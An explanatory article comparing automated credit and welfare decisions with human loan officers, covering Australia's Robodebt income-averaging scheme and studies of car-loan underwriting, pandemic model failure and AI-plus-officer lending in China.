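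The officer who reviews two files an hour gets through 480 in 30 eight-hour days. If she made the same mistake at the same rate, she would get about five wrong. But the lender would need 625 officers to decide 10,000 cases a day, and if they all trusted the same faulty records, they would also make 3,000 mistakes in those 30 days. The danger comes from applying one faulty rule or record to everybody, which people can also do. Automation makes this cheaper, and it removes 625 people who might have phoned an applicant and discovered the error.

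Software does have an advantage once someone finds the fault. The lender can correct it in one place and search its records for everyone affected. If 625 officers each have their own bad habits, no single correction will fix them all, and it may be hard to work out whom they treated wrongly.

The lender can also find the fault sooner without reviewing every case. If staff check 100 randomly chosen decisions a day, they have a 63 per cent chance of picking at least one affected case on the first day and a 99 per cent chance by the end of the fifth. By then the lender would have made about 500 wrong decisions instead of 3,000. At half an hour each, the checks would keep six or seven officers busy. They have to include refusals, because a wrongly refused applicant never shows up as a bad loan. The checks don't help people the fault has already harmed, and they work only if staff can recognise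 the fault and someone has the power and the will to act on it.

### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, issued false or unproven debts to hundreds of thousands of people. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry led by Catherine Holmes, investigated it, and Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reprints the inquiry's overview. The scheme used simple division for its central calculation and didn't depend on AI.

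Australian income support depends on what a person earns each fortnight, but the tax office had only the total that each employer had paid them over a longer period, often a year. Robodebt compared this total with the income the person had declared while on benefits. If the two differed, the department that ran the scheme told the person to explain the difference online. If they didn't reply, couldn't explain it or merely confirmed the employer's total, the software spread that total evenly over the fortnights in the period. For any fortnight in which this average was too high for the benefit they had received, the software counted the excess benefit as a debt.

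For example, suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for the first half of the year, then loses her job and claims benefits for the second half. She truthfully reports no income while claiming. Her employer reports A$26,000 for the year, which averages A$1,000 a fortnight. To keep the rules simple, suppose her benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar she earns above A$100 a fortnight. The software would then calculate that she had been overpaid A$450 in each of 13 fortnights, and give her a debt of A$5,850 although she owed nothing. The scheme could add a 10 per cent penalty.

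This was a common situation. The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* quotes someone who had much the same result after working full-time for six months and then stopping to study. In 2014, according to the same article, about 53 per cent of Australia's casual workers had pay that varied from one pay period to the next.

### The checks that disappeared

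The department had compared its records with the tax office's for years, but previously a difference only prompted an investigation. Each year, compliance officers reviewed about 20,000 files with the largest differences and the strongest signs of overpayment. An officer read the file, contacted the person and, if that didn't settle the matter, required employers to provide more precise pay records. Officers sometimes used averaging, but only in limited circumstances and often when the person agreed that it matched their real income.

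Robodebt's designers wanted to examine 866,857 possible overpayments from three financial years. At the old rate this would have taken 43 years, so the expected savings depended on removing most of the human work. The department stopped checking with employers and left recipients to prove they had not been overpaid. Some needed payslips from five years earlier, although the department's website had told people to keep them for six months. It left the compliance team's telephone number off the letters so that people would have to respond online. By late 2016 it was sending 20,000 notices a week, as many as its officers had previously reviewed in a year.

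The extra speed was probably less useful than it seemed. The Royal Commission pointed out that officers had already reviewed the 20,000 or so most promising files for each year, which had probably yielded most of the money. The new system could process far more cases, but these were the ones with the least to recover.

Many letters went to old addresses or online accounts that people no longer checked. In trials in 2015, only about 40 per cent of recipients had made contact, so the department could have expected most cases to end in averaging. By 27 January 2017, it had used averaging to raise debts against 99,404 people, 76 per cent of those who had gone through the online system. Michigan's fraud system had also penalised people for not answering messages they may never have seen.

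### Why complaints did not stop it

The faults became public within months. In December 2016 and January 2017, newspapers and social media carried many stories of people with plainly wrong debts, some of whom had first learned of the debts from debt collectors. There were reports of a young man's suicide. The country's main association of welfare organisations wrote to the minister explaining why averaging gave wrong answers. The government responded by attacking its critics and insisting that it had not changed how it assessed income.

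In 2014, before the scheme began, lawyers at the department responsible for benefits policy had warned that averaging might not be consistent with the law, which required actual fortnightly income. The 2015 Cabinet proposal didn't mention averaging and said no new legislation was needed. Early in 2017 the department obtained new in-house advice, which cited no law, that averaging was acceptable as a last resort.

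The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, then investigated the scheme. Officials gave him the new advice and, when he pressed them, the old advice with a false explanation of why it no longer applied. In April 2017 he reported technical problems but accepted that the debts were accurate on the available information. Ministers and officials then used his report for years as proof that the scheme was lawful. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that two officials had engaged in serious corrupt conduct, one by intentionally misleading the Ombudsman and the other by misleading the policy department while it was preparing the Cabinet proposal. It found no corrupt conduct by the other four people whom the Royal Commission had referred.

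People could also appeal to a tribunal, but the debt notices didn't explain how the department had calculated the debt, which made it hard to know what to dispute. Some appealed and won, because tribunal members ruled that an average could not by itself prove a debt. The department recalculated those people's debts and kept using averages for everyone else. If it disagreed with the rulings, it should have appealed against them, but it didn't. The tribunal did not publish decisions at this level, so few other people could learn from them. An appeal to a person can correct an individual decision while the process keeps making the same mistake.

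In August 2018 a law firm told the policy department in a draft that the method was not permissible, but officials never asked for a final version. In 2019 two people took the government to the Federal Court, and the Solicitor-General, one of its most senior lawyers, advised that averages alone could not prove a debt. The government stopped relying solely on averages only after this, in November 2019, almost three years after the public outcry. Many people had noticed the fault early, but the errors continued until someone with enough power forced the government to stop, whereas the errors in the example of the 3,000 wrong decisions ended when somebody noticed the fault.

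### The bill

The 2015 budget package that contained Robodebt was supposed to save A$1.7 billion over five years. In 2020 the government agreed to write off debts totalling A$1.751 billion and to refund the A$746 million that about 381,000 people had paid. *Accountability and justice*, a paper that called for a Royal Commission, put the number of people with illegitimate debts at about 433,000, including those who had paid nothing.

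The government also settled a class action for A$112 million on top of the refunds, but lawyers successfully challenged that settlement after the Royal Commission uncovered new information. In June 2026 the Federal Court approved a further A$548.5 million, of which about 125,000 claimants will share A$475 million, or A$3,800 each on average (SBS News, *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved*, 2026). In August the company that had funded the case went to an appeals court over the payout (Caulfield, *Robodebt class action funder goes to appeals court over payout*, 2026). *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free* (AAP News) describes plans to exempt the compensation from tax and from the income tests for benefits. Parliament passed the bill in September (OPAX, *Knox Class Action (Facilitation) Bill 2026*, 2026).

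### How much of this was automation's fault?

Some of Robodebt's faults came from its software, but the most important ones came from people who chose an unlawful rule and defended it.

| Fault | Automation's part | Part of law and management |
|---|---|---|
| Averages stood in for actual income | It applied them to far more people | Officials adopted the method despite legal advice |
| Nobody obtained employers' pay records before raising a debt | It could raise debts without an officer's enquiries | Managers cut the enquiries to save money and put the burden of proof on recipients |
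| People who did not reply received debts | It raised them without confirming that a letter had arrived | Managers went ahead although most people in the trials had not made contact |
| Some income disappeared or counted twice | The software deleted declared income and failed to match employers' names | Managers launched the system in a hurry, before testing its screens on users |
| People paid penalties without proof of wrongdoing | It added 10 per cent automatically | Officials seem never to have considered the legal grounds |
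| The scheme continued after warnings and rulings | None | Officials hid advice, and the department ignored tribunal decisions |

The old procedure would probably have prevented many of the false debts, because an officer who asked an employer for pay records could see when someone had worked. But having a person involved was not enough. In 2015 the department ran a manual version of Robodebt, and the staff handling those cases also relied on the employer's total when a recipient didn't reply. After the online system proved inadequate, the department brought in large numbers of temporary workers to answer enquiries, who could help callers with their own cases but could not change the rule that had produced the debts.

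The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme made two recommendations specifically about automated decisions. It said the government should consider creating a consistent legal framework for them and giving a public body the power to monitor and audit the systems that make them. The framework would include a clear way to seek review, plain explanations, and rules and algorithms that independent experts can examine. Neither recommendation would require a person to approve every decision.

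## Does software judge borrowers better than a loan officer?

A lender has to give its software and its loan officers the same mix of applicants to find out which judges borrowers better. Officers usually get the harder cases, so comparing default rates without doing this would be unfair to them. One large US car lender assigned applications at random, and the software's loans were more profitable and defaulted less often than the officers' loans. At other car lenders, software may have done worse than people during the pandemic, but the evidence for that is much weaker.

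### Two million car loan applications

Most Americans who borrow to buy a car do so through the dealer, who sends their application to several lenders. Each lender refuses or offers terms, and the dealer picks the offer that earns it the most among those the buyer will accept. The lender's underwriter therefore has to judge the risk and also beat other bids, usually three to ten.

In *Rise of the Machines*, Jansen, Nguyen and Shams (2025) studied the lender's use of software alongside its underwriters, which began in 2013. The lender sent each application either to the software or to a person, with equal probability. The test covered about 2 million applications from 4,000 dealerships and led to about 140,000 loans, Jansen and colleagues said in a 2021 talk. Dealers and borrowers didn't know about it, according to an early draft of the study, *Human vs. Machine* (2020). The borrowers mostly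 had poor credit records. They paid almost 19 per cent interest on average, and nearly a quarter defaulted.

The lender made a profit of 26.4 per cent on the money it put into loans that people approved. Its profit on automated loans was 2.7 percentage points higher, a relative increase of 10.2 per cent. The default rate on automated loans was 1.6 percentage points lower, a relative fall of 6.8 per cent. The software and the underwriters made roughly the same number of loans, so these differences didn't come from the software lending much less.

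Some of the extra profit came from interest rates, which were 0.44 percentage points higher on automated loans. On a typical loan of $17,800 over 69 months, that adds about $4.50 a month, or just over $300 if the borrower pays to the end. The full 2.7-point increase in profit is worth about $480, so higher interest can't explain all of it. Fewer defaults probably account for much of the rest.

About 41 per cent of the loans were still running when the data ended in July 2019, so the researchers estimated their eventual profit from the lender's earlier loans. This doesn't seem to have distorted the result, since the gain was 2.5 points for the about 18,900 loans whose full term had passed.

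A harder problem is that the researchers couldn't see the rejected applications. Indarte (2021), in a discussion of *Rise of the Machines*, pointed out that this makes the random assignment difficult to check, because the check should compare everyone who applied, not just those who got a loan. If the lender had quietly sent difficult cases to its staff, the software would look better than it was. Nothing suggests that the lender did this, but readers have to rely on its account.

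The lender's software was also quite simple. Jansen and colleagues describe it in their online appendix as an equation with weights from a regression on past loans, much like the scorecard that took 40 points off for a lawsuit. The experiment therefore can't show how officers compare with the AI systems of 2026, though a model that predicts better from the same records would presumably increase the software's lead.

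### Why the underwriters did worse

The gap was widest for the riskiest borrowers. The appendix divides borrowers into thirds by credit score and by how much they owed relative to their income:

| Credit score | High debt | Medium debt | Low debt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 5.3 | 4.0 | 2.4 |
| Medium | 3.5 | 2.9 | 1.8 |
| High | 2.4 | 2.5 | 2.6 |

*Extra profit on automated loans, in percentage points*

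Jansen and colleagues describe the results for simple, low-risk loans as similar, although the software was still about two and a half points ahead among borrowers with high scores. One would expect a smaller gap there, because almost any sensible method will approve someone with a good score and few debts on much the same terms.

One explanation for the larger gap elsewhere is that people struggle to weigh many facts at once. The software's advantage grew with a loan's complexity, which the researchers measured by how far a statistical model's forecast was likely to miss. However, the lender had given its underwriters a chart that sorted borrowers into a few risk tiers, each with its own interest rate, while the software used the borrower's exact figures. Some of the gap may therefore be due to the chart's lack of detail rather than the underwriters' ability to weigh the facts.

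The other explanation is that the underwriters had different interests from the lender. They earned about $41 for each contract, according to Indarte, plus a quarterly payment that depended on how their loans performed. The $41 gave them a reason to offer terms that would win the auction even if the loan was poor.

A rule about loan size shows this. If a risky borrower wanted more than 125 per cent of the car's value, the underwriter needed an exception and had to charge more. Just below that limit, she could still make a competitive offer. Borrowers whom underwriters approved just under the limit had lower credit scores, higher debts and more past bankruptcies than one would otherwise expect. On these loans, the software's advantage in defaults over three years was 8 percentage points larger than on other loans near the limit, and its advantage in profit rose to 7.5 points.

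These two explanations are hard to separate. Indarte asked whether complex loans might be easier to manipulate because a manager would find it harder to see that the price is wrong. The distinction matters because a lender could deal with a conflict of interest by changing how it pays its staff. In the experiment, software beat this lender's underwriters, who worked with this chart and this pay scheme. Better-managed underwriters might have lost by less.

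### What officers overlook and what they notice

Liu (2020), in *Assessing Human Information Processing in Lending Decisions*, studied loan officers at a Chinese lender that made small, unsecured loans to businesses from 2011 to 2015. These officers did not have to win an auction to make a loan. The lender assigned applicants to them at random and charged everyone about the same interest, so an officer mainly decided whether to lend and how much. Officers could see 70 pieces of hard information, and could also phone the applicant, their family or their colleagues.

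Liu trained a model on some of the loans and tested it on the rest. The model kept each month's loan sizes but matched the largest loans to the safest applicants. For example, if officers had lent 80,000 yuan to the riskiest of three applicants and 30,000 to the safest, it would have swapped the two. Liu calculates that this would have raised the lender's profit by at least 38 per cent. No lender tried it, and the figure depends on an estimate of how borrowers would have coped with larger or smaller loans.

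In the model, 147 variables helped to predict repayment (some of the 70 facts, such as a borrower's industry, produce several variables). Each officer's decisions reflected only 25 to 56 of them. The officers also seemed to add facts up one by one and miss how they combine. For example, education might matter in some industries but not in others.

When a borrower had a strikingly bad figure, such as a sharp fall in cash flow, loan officers cut the loan by more than the risk justified. Such figures did indicate higher risk, since 28.1 per cent of borrowers who defaulted had at least one, compared with 15.8 per cent of those who did not.

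The same figures also led officers to find out more. Liu uses the part of a decision that hard information can't explain as a measure of soft information, and it strongly predicted repayment. Officers gathered more soft information when the accounts contained something alarming. That makes sense, because an officer learns a lot about a business by finding out that a bad month was a one-off, while a call to someone with ordinary accounts is unlikely to change anything. The applicant with the leaking roof got a call for a similar reason.

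Liu's officers therefore weighed the records badly but were good at finding out what the records left out. The car lender's underwriters had less chance to do this, and their extra information sometimes came from the dealer, who wanted to sell the car. Neither study tested officers who start from a model's recommendation and could perhaps combine it with what they find out themselves.

### When the past stops being a guide

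A model learns from old loans, so it can fail when new borrowers are unlike the old ones, a problem called distribution shift. In 2020, many people suddenly lost their jobs. Relief programmes also let borrowers postpone payments and gave them money, which raised credit scores, so a score of 700 no longer indicated the same risk as in 2019. A lender can't retrain its model until it sees how the new loans turn out, which takes months or years. A loan officer who reads that restaurants are closing can be more careful with waiters' applications the same day.

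Khoei (2025), in *When Models Fail*, tested whether officers coped better. US lenders that package car loans for public sale to investors must publish data on each loan, including whether software or a person approved it. Many lenders' software decides the clear cases and passes the rest to an analyst, so Khoei had to compare similar borrowers, some approved by software and others by an analyst.

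Two lenders unintentionally made it possible to compare software with loan officers on similar borrowers. At Nissan's finance company, the share of automated approvals jumps by 16 percentage points at a credit score of 720. At Volkswagen's, it jumps by 20 points at 660 and 24 points at 700. A borrower with a score of 719 is very similar to one with 721, but software is less likely to have approved her. If borrowers just above these cutoffs default more than expected, automation is a plausible cause.

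Since the line changes who decides for only some borrowers, the difference has to be scaled up. Suppose automation is 5.6 percentage points more common just above it, which is about what Khoei found during the pandemic after adjusting for other differences, and defaults are 0.8 points more common. If automation caused all the extra defaults, its effect on the borrowers concerned was:

0.8/0.056 = 14.3 percentage points

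Khoei's results for about 180,000 new-car loans made from 2018 to 2022 were:

| Default within | Extra defaults on automated loans before the pandemic | Change after it began | Average default rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 1.3 points (not significant) | +3.6 points | 0.3% |
| 24 months | 0.5 points (not significant) | +9.1 points | 1.4% |
| 36 months | 1.6 points (not significant) | +14.3 points | 2.7% |

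Khoei attributes this to officers becoming more cautious. Automated loans became larger and covered more of the car's value, relative to loans that officers approved. Khoei takes this to mean that officers tightened their terms while the software's stayed the same, and suggests that officers recognised that credit scores were inflated and anticipated lay-offs in certain industries. The data don't record officers' reasons. Khoei also says that officers shortened loans, but the estimated effect is not statistically significant.

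Over a longer period the gap narrowed, which would fit with lenders updating their models as new repayment data came in.

### Why the pandemic estimates are probably too high

The estimates are very large relative to the low default rate. They are also imprecise, as the 36-month figure could plausibly be anything from about 2.5 to 26 points. Khoei's averages imply that software approved about 41 per cent of these loans during the pandemic. If each had carried an extra 14.3-point risk, that alone would have pushed the default rate to almost 6 per cent, but the rate was lower than before. At best, then, the estimate applies only to the few borrowers for whom the line made a difference.

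A general fall in defaults could even have produced much of the effect. The same averages imply that about 2.1 per cent of loans made before the pandemic defaulted within 24 months, compared with about 0.6 per cent of later ones. Before the pandemic, 2.5 per cent of borrowers just below the lines defaulted, compared with 1.8 per cent of those just above. If both rates then fell by 70 per cent, the gap would have shrunk from 0.7 to about 0.2 points without any change in how well anyone judged borrowers. Scaling up that half-point change gives about 9 points, roughly Khoei's 24-month result. Khoei adjusts for credit scores, but in the same way before and after the pandemic, so the adjustment may not remove this problem.

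The results also changed between versions. The July draft of *When Models Fail* (2025) used 13,924 loans issued up to September 2020 and estimated the 36-month effect at 6.3 points. In that sample, neither loan size nor the loan's share of the car's value changed significantly, so the evidence that officers became more cautious depends on which loans the analysis includes.

Khoei's second comparison gives more believable numbers. It compares lenders that automate everything, such as Ford Credit, with those that also use people, such as Toyota's finance company. Defaults within 36 months rose by 2.6 percentage points at the fully automated lenders relative to the others, mainly among borrowers with lower credit scores. But before the pandemic the default rate was 8.3 per cent at the lenders that also use people and 2.2 per cent at the automated ones, so the first group's rate had much more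 room to fall. Khoei compares borrowers with similar scores and incomes, which should make the comparison fairer, but the two groups of lenders may differ in other ways. The automated lenders also raised their interest rates by 0.4 percentage points more, which may have made their loans slightly harder to repay.

### Why lenders didn't send more loans to people

If officers were coping better, lenders had a good reason to give them more cases, but Khoei reports that lenders moved only 2.6 per cent of loans to manual review. Lenders that had automated everything had no underwriters to turn to. Elsewhere, existing underwriters were already busy, and new ones needed time to learn the lender's policies and get to know its dealers. Mortgage lenders had the same trouble hiring in 2020.

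Even this small shift is doubtful. The share of automated loans near the lines at Nissan and Volkswagen seems to have risen from 28 per cent before the pandemic to the 41 per cent mentioned above. If these lenders were letting their software approve more people, some of the extra defaults may have come from that decision rather than from an outdated model.

A lender without underwriters can still react to a crisis. Itzhak Ben-David and colleagues, whom Khoei cites, found that online lenders to small businesses cut back or stopped lending in March 2020 as their models became unreliable. A few managers can do that, or raise the cut-off for everyone in a struggling industry. Khoei's findings therefore support having someone watch for changes in the world more than they support having an officer read every file.

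### Do the studies contradict each other?

The car-loan studies covered different borrowers and periods. Jansen and colleagues followed people with poor credit through six fairly calm years. Khoei's borrowers near the lines had much better credit, and their default rates showed no significant difference before the pandemic. Khoei argues that this agrees with the experiment, in which the gap was smaller for safer borrowers. The results are compatible, but Khoei's pre-pandemic estimate is so imprecise that automated loans could have defaulted 10 percentage points more often or 10 points less often.

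Software may well be better than a loan officer in normal times and worse in a sudden crisis. Its advantage in the experiment was greatest with risky borrowers, and Khoei also found the largest deterioration among them. These borrowers are the hardest to judge, so a formula makes the most difference with them, helping when the future resembles the past and doing damage when it doesn't. The experiment deserves considerably more weight than Khoei's finding, though, because a lender assigned applications at random and the result doesn't rely on scaling up small differences.

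This finding may not apply to every kind of loan. Indarte asked whether software would do worse where soft information matters more, perhaps in lending to small businesses. Liu's simulation suggests that even there a model could use the records better than officers do, but it doesn't show that the lender could drop the officers' phone calls. Car loans are also unusual because people try hard to keep the car that gets them to work, so a higher interest rate may cause fewer defaults than it would on other loans.

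### The people who didn't get a loan

All these results concern people who received a loan. About 1.86 million of the applications in the experiment led to no loan, because the lender refused them or another lender made a better offer. Nobody knows how many of the refused applicants would have repaid, or whether software or people wrongly refused more applicants. Jansen and colleagues found that the software's extra profit was about the same whatever the racial make-up of the area around the dealership, but that doesn't show whether it refused people fairly.

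The experiment also measures success from the lender's point of view. A better judgement can help a borrower by saving her from a loan she can't repay and from losing her car, but the experiment also counts it as a gain when she pays another $300 in interest. No one recorded whether applicants understood the decision or had a chance to explain themselves.

The same gap affects the case for human caution. If officers did tighten their terms in 2020, they probably avoided some defaults. But defaults then fell, so the officers may also have turned down many people who would have repaid, or lent them too little.

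## What does a loan officer add to an algorithm's recommendation?

If a loan officer always agreed with the model, the lender would make the same loans without her. Any effect she has on the lender's profits therefore comes from the cases where she overrides the model.

### The arithmetic of overrides

Suppose an AI decides 900 of 1,000 applications correctly. An officer reviews them all, corrects 40 per cent of the AI's errors and wrongly reverses 5 per cent of its correct decisions:

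errors corrected = 100 × 0.40 = 40

correct decisions reversed = 900 × 0.05 = 45

The lender ends up with 895 correct decisions, five fewer than if it had sent her home. She is eight times as likely to reverse a wrong decision as a right one, which sounds like good judgement, but the AI makes nine times as many right decisions as wrong ones. If *a* is the AI's accuracy, *c* the share of its errors that she corrects and *r* the share of its correct decisions that she reverses, she improves accuracy only when:

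*c*/*r* > *a*/(1 − *a*)

The better the AI, the harder this becomes. The table shows the same officer working with four different models.

| AI's correct decisions per 1,000 | Errors she corrects | Correct decisions she reverses | Net effect | *c*/*r* needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 80 | 40 | +40 | 4 |
| 900 | 40 | 45 | −5 | 9 |
| 950 | 20 | 47.5 | −27.5 | 19 |
| 990 | 4 | 49.5 | −45.5 | 99 |

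An officer who was useful alongside an old scorecard can therefore become harmful when the lender buys a better model, even though her judgement hasn't changed. She can become useful again without spotting more errors if she reverses fewer correct decisions. With the 900-case model, if she reversed only 2 per cent of the correct decisions, she would lose 18 correct decisions and gain 40.

The officer's value also depends on how much money each override gains or loses. The lender in this example earns $800 when a borrower repays and loses $5,000 when one defaults. If the officer used all 85 overrides to refuse people whom the AI had accepted, she would save the lender $200,000 by avoiding 40 defaults and lose it $36,000 by turning away 45 people who would have repaid. The lender would be $164,000 better off despite making less accurate decisions, although those 45 people would be wrongly refused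 loans. If she used all 85 to approve people whom the AI had refused, the lender would earn $32,000 on the good loans and lose $225,000 on the bad ones. To break even, she would have to be right about 86 per cent of the refusals she reversed, but only 14 per cent of the approvals.

### A lender that brought its officers back

In *The Value of Man in AI + Man* (2026), Chen, Cheng and colleagues studied a small-business lender in Zhejiang, China. From 2016 to 2020, its loan officers made the decisions. From 2021 to mid-2023, an AI decided every application without them. Since then, the AI has recommended a decision and an officer has made the final one.

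The company had two reasons for bringing people back. Regulators had capped its interest rates at 24 per cent, so the AI could no longer offset high risk by charging more. Competition had also increased, and the company wanted to lend to a wider range of small businesses, for which it expected soft information to matter more. Neither reason implies that the AI had judged its earlier customers badly. The company recruited experienced officers from other lenders for the new system.

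A customer officer first helps the applicant fill in the form. The AI, which uses boosted trees, then combines the form with more than 20,000 variables from sources such as the central bank's credit registry and records of the applicant's spending. It recommends approval or rejection and suggests an amount, an interest rate and a term, even for applications it recommends rejecting. The company assigns the case at random to a loan officer, who meets the applicant and the customer officer online for about 30 minutes. The loan officer then decides whether to lend and on what terms, and has to write down her reasons.

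Chen and colleagues analysed 18,490 loans that 24 officers approved in 2024. The officers were a good deal more generous than the AI:

| | AI's recommendation | Officers' decision |
|---|---|---|
| Average credit limit | 126,947 yuan | 161,846 yuan |
| Average interest rate | 18.15% | 14.51% |
| Average term | 16.6 months | 24.6 months |

The AI had recommended rejecting 61 per cent of these loans. By the arithmetic above, reversing so many refusals should be dangerous, yet the company rarely failed to recover the money it had lent. The AI may have been too cautious, but the company also has strong methods of collecting debts. If a borrower doesn't pay, its staff may contact relatives, friends and business partners to shame them into it, and China has no personal bankruptcy. Some of these loans may therefore have been mistakes that the borrower's family repaid.

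### Did the officers raise profits?

Chen and colleagues estimate that the officers' changes raised profit by an average of 0.209 per cent of the amount borrowed, with a median gain of 0.177 per cent. They report that officers improved on the AI in 57 per cent of loans. The results vary widely around that small average, with a standard deviation of about 6 percentage points and a long tail of large losses.

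A draft from December 2025 had the opposite result, with an average effect of −0.495 per cent, a median of 0.020 per cent and a gain on 52 per cent of loans. The main change since then is that, where the AI wanted to reject a loan, the researchers now assume that the company would have lent the money to other customers at the previous month's average interest rate. This lowers the average rate in the AI's hypothetical portfolio to 16.39 per cent, below the 18.15 per cent that the AI recommended, and so makes the officers look better. Because the average effect changes sign with this one assumption, it does not reliably show whether the company gained or lost by bringing its officers back.

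The method also gives officers credit for lending more. In the paper's worked example, the AI recommended a limit of 100,000 yuan at 15.8 per cent interest, and the officer approved 200,000 yuan at 13.8 per cent. The customer borrowed 100,000 yuan, and the company made 5,933 yuan on the loan. Because the AI's limit was half the officer's, Chen and colleagues assume that the customer would have borrowed half as much under the AI's limit, which would have earned the company 3,491 yuan. The officer's changes therefore count as a gain of 2,442 yuan, or 2.44 per cent of the loan.

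But this customer borrowed no more than the AI would have allowed. If they had borrowed the same 100,000 yuan on the AI's terms, the company would have made about 6,980 yuan, roughly 1,050 yuan more than with the officer's changes. Chen and colleagues defend their assumption by showing that borrowing rises by about 0.9 yuan for each extra yuan of credit. That is reasonable evidence, although officers may also give higher limits to customers who want to borrow more.

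Overall, the officers made about 9 per cent more profit than the AI would have, but by offering 27 per cent more credit. If the company has limited money to lend, it could have lent the extra money to somebody else. The profit figure also leaves out the officers' pay.

### Which loans went better and which went worse

Chen and colleagues were less interested in the average gain from officers' changes than in when those changes help, so they compared the estimated gain across loans in different circumstances. To identify soft information, they had three assistants sort 2,000 of the officers' written comments by topic, then used these to train a language model that sorted the rest.

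| Circumstance | Share of loans | Difference in the officer's contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Comments mention support from the borrower's family | 12.7% | +0.46 |
| Comments explain a lawsuit or unusual cash flow | 15.0% | +0.44 |
| Comments are among the longest quarter | 25.3% | +0.37 |
| A client or acquaintance referred the borrower | 34.3% | +0.22 |
| Comments discuss the prospects of the business | 14.1% | +0.22 |
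| Officer approved the loan at a peak hour | 25.6% | −0.23 |
| Officer approved it just before or after a holiday | 5.0% | −0.39 |
| Officer asked for records the AI had already processed | 17.6% | −0.48 |
| Customer officer works in a remote province | 12.6% | −0.60 |
| Officer was behind on approvals that day | 41.1% | −0.70 |
| Officer and borrower come from the same province | 5.0% | −1.00 |
| Borrower has loans from other lenders | 38.3% | −1.47 |

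*Differences in percentage points of the amount borrowed, compared with other loans*

An officer's explanation of a lawsuit is associated with about 700 yuan of extra profit on 160,000 yuan of borrowing. In one such explanation, the officer noted that the borrower expected to settle a dispute within two months and would then have money coming in. Chen and colleagues also separated the loans the AI recommended rejecting from those it recommended approving. Explaining a lawsuit or similar problem was associated with a gain of 1.07 points in the first group and had no clear effect in the second. This makes sense, because an explanation is most useful when the problem is what led the AI to recommend rejection.

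Officers did worse with borrowers from their own province, presumably because they were more lenient, although the shared background might also have given them useful information. The company assigns cases at random, so officers couldn't have picked these borrowers. The result for remote provinces has a different explanation. Loan officers are supposed to visit customer officers to check that they aren't misrepresenting applicants, but probably visit distant ones less often.

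The company also pressures its officers to approve more loans, with a large screen in the meeting room that shows everyone's approvals in real time. Chen and colleagues count an officer as under pressure when she has approved fewer loans that day than the median officer had by the same time in the previous week. Officers were under pressure for two loans in five, so the 0.70-point loss from pressure affects far more of the company's lending than the 1.00-point loss from shared origins.

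Chen and colleagues interpret the last row of the table as algorithm aversion, a tendency to disregard a model's advice even when it is better than one's own judgement. The AI should have an advantage when a borrower owes money to several lenders, because there is a lot of hard information to combine. Officers kept changing the AI's terms for these borrowers, even though a label on the screen identified them. One officer told the researchers that "we have better judgement than the model". That quotation supports their interpretation, but these borrowers may be difficult for anyone to judge. Asking again for bank statements might likewise reflect distrust or ordinary care, and its effect becomes uncertain when the researchers consider all the circumstances together.

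The evidence on fatigue could also reflect hurry. The peak hours are from ten to eleven in the morning and from four to five in the afternoon. Officers start at eight, so those approving loans at ten are probably more hurried than tired. In either case, a heavy workload seems to make decisions slower and slightly worse, which is a risk for lenders that run their officers close to full capacity.

Together, these circumstances leave most of the variation in officers' contributions unexplained. The strongest of them is loans from other lenders, and the statistical model that includes it accounts for only 2.4 per cent of the variation.

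### Paying officers for good loans

Until July 2024, the company had no formal rule for evaluating its officers, who tended to focus on the number of loans they approved. It then began giving equal weight to that number and to the default rate on loans they had approved in the previous 12 months.

After this, soft information became more valuable. The gain associated with family support rose from 0.20 to 0.79 points, and the gain associated with business prospects rose from almost nothing to 0.47. Officers who will be judged on later defaults have less reason to do favours, and the loss on borrowers from the officer's own province fell from 1.57 points to 0.31, which is too small to distinguish from zero.

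Other problems got worse. The loss from being behind on approvals grew from 0.60 to 0.94 points, perhaps because officers still had to keep up their approval numbers while taking more care over each loan. The loss at peak hours rose from zero to 0.60 points. Officers also did worse with borrowers who had several loans, and Chen and colleagues think the officers relied less on the AI once their pay depended more on the outcome.

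The new rule may not have caused all of this, because the company reorganised at about the same time. One executive had previously run both the loan officers' department and the customer recruitment department, whose main measure of success is the number of loans. The company separated the two, which could also have made officers less willing to do favours.

### Why the losses are more believable than the gains

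Liu, who also studied the Chinese officers described earlier, discussed *The Value of Man in AI + Man* and was most troubled by Chen and colleagues' assumption that a borrower who defaulted on the officer's terms would also have defaulted on the AI's. Suppose the AI recommends 50,000 yuan, the officer approves 200,000, and the repayments ruin the business. Lending too much is the clearest way an officer could do harm, but the calculation assumes that the AI's smaller loan would have ended in default too. The researchers repeated their analysis using only loans without a default and found broadly similar patterns, but this excludes the cases that worry Liu.

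The data also omit everyone the officers refused, because Chinese privacy law prevents the company from keeping their records. Chen and colleagues say that officers rarely refuse someone the AI would accept, so both would have turned down most of the missing applicants. Liu agrees that their absence matters little for the average. It matters more for soft information. If an officer hears that a borrower's son will help with the repayments but doesn't believe it, she may refuse the loan, and the case won't be in the data. The data keep the cases where she believed such a promise, which makes this kind of information look more useful than it is.

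Liu expects the missing cases to have the opposite effect on the results for favours and sales pressure. Stricter officers refuse more of the doubtful loans, and those refusals are missing from the data, so leniency may do more harm than estimated.

A test by Chen and colleagues supports the same conclusion. They assumed that customers would have borrowed the same amount under the AI, up to its limit, which removes most of the benefit attributed to officers for lending more. The losses associated with shared origins, remote provinces and pressure all remained clear. Only two of the five kinds of soft information still had a detectable benefit. One was the explanation of lawsuits and unusual cash flow, whose benefit fell to 0.18 points. The study therefore gives fairly good evidence that favours and sales pressure worsen officers' decisions, and weaker evidence that their interviews improve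 them.

### A slider for 428 lenders

Chen and colleagues had to estimate what would have happened without the officers' changes. Costello, Down and Mehta (2019) avoided this problem in *Machine + Man* by running an experiment that gave some lenders, but not others, more freedom to depart from a model. The lenders were companies that sell goods to other businesses on trade credit, which lets the customer pay later. Trade credit normally carries no interest, so the lender mainly decides how much each customer may owe.

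All 428 lenders used a platform called Credit2B, and Costello served on its advisory board. The platform's neural network estimated how likely each customer was to pay on time and recommended a credit limit. Many lenders needed the platform's report to get a loan approved, which made it awkward to depart from the recommendation. At the end of November 2018, the researchers gave about half of the lenders, chosen at random, a slider for raising or lowering the limit in the report. An email told these lenders to use it if they had private information about a customer. The lenders did not know about the experiment.

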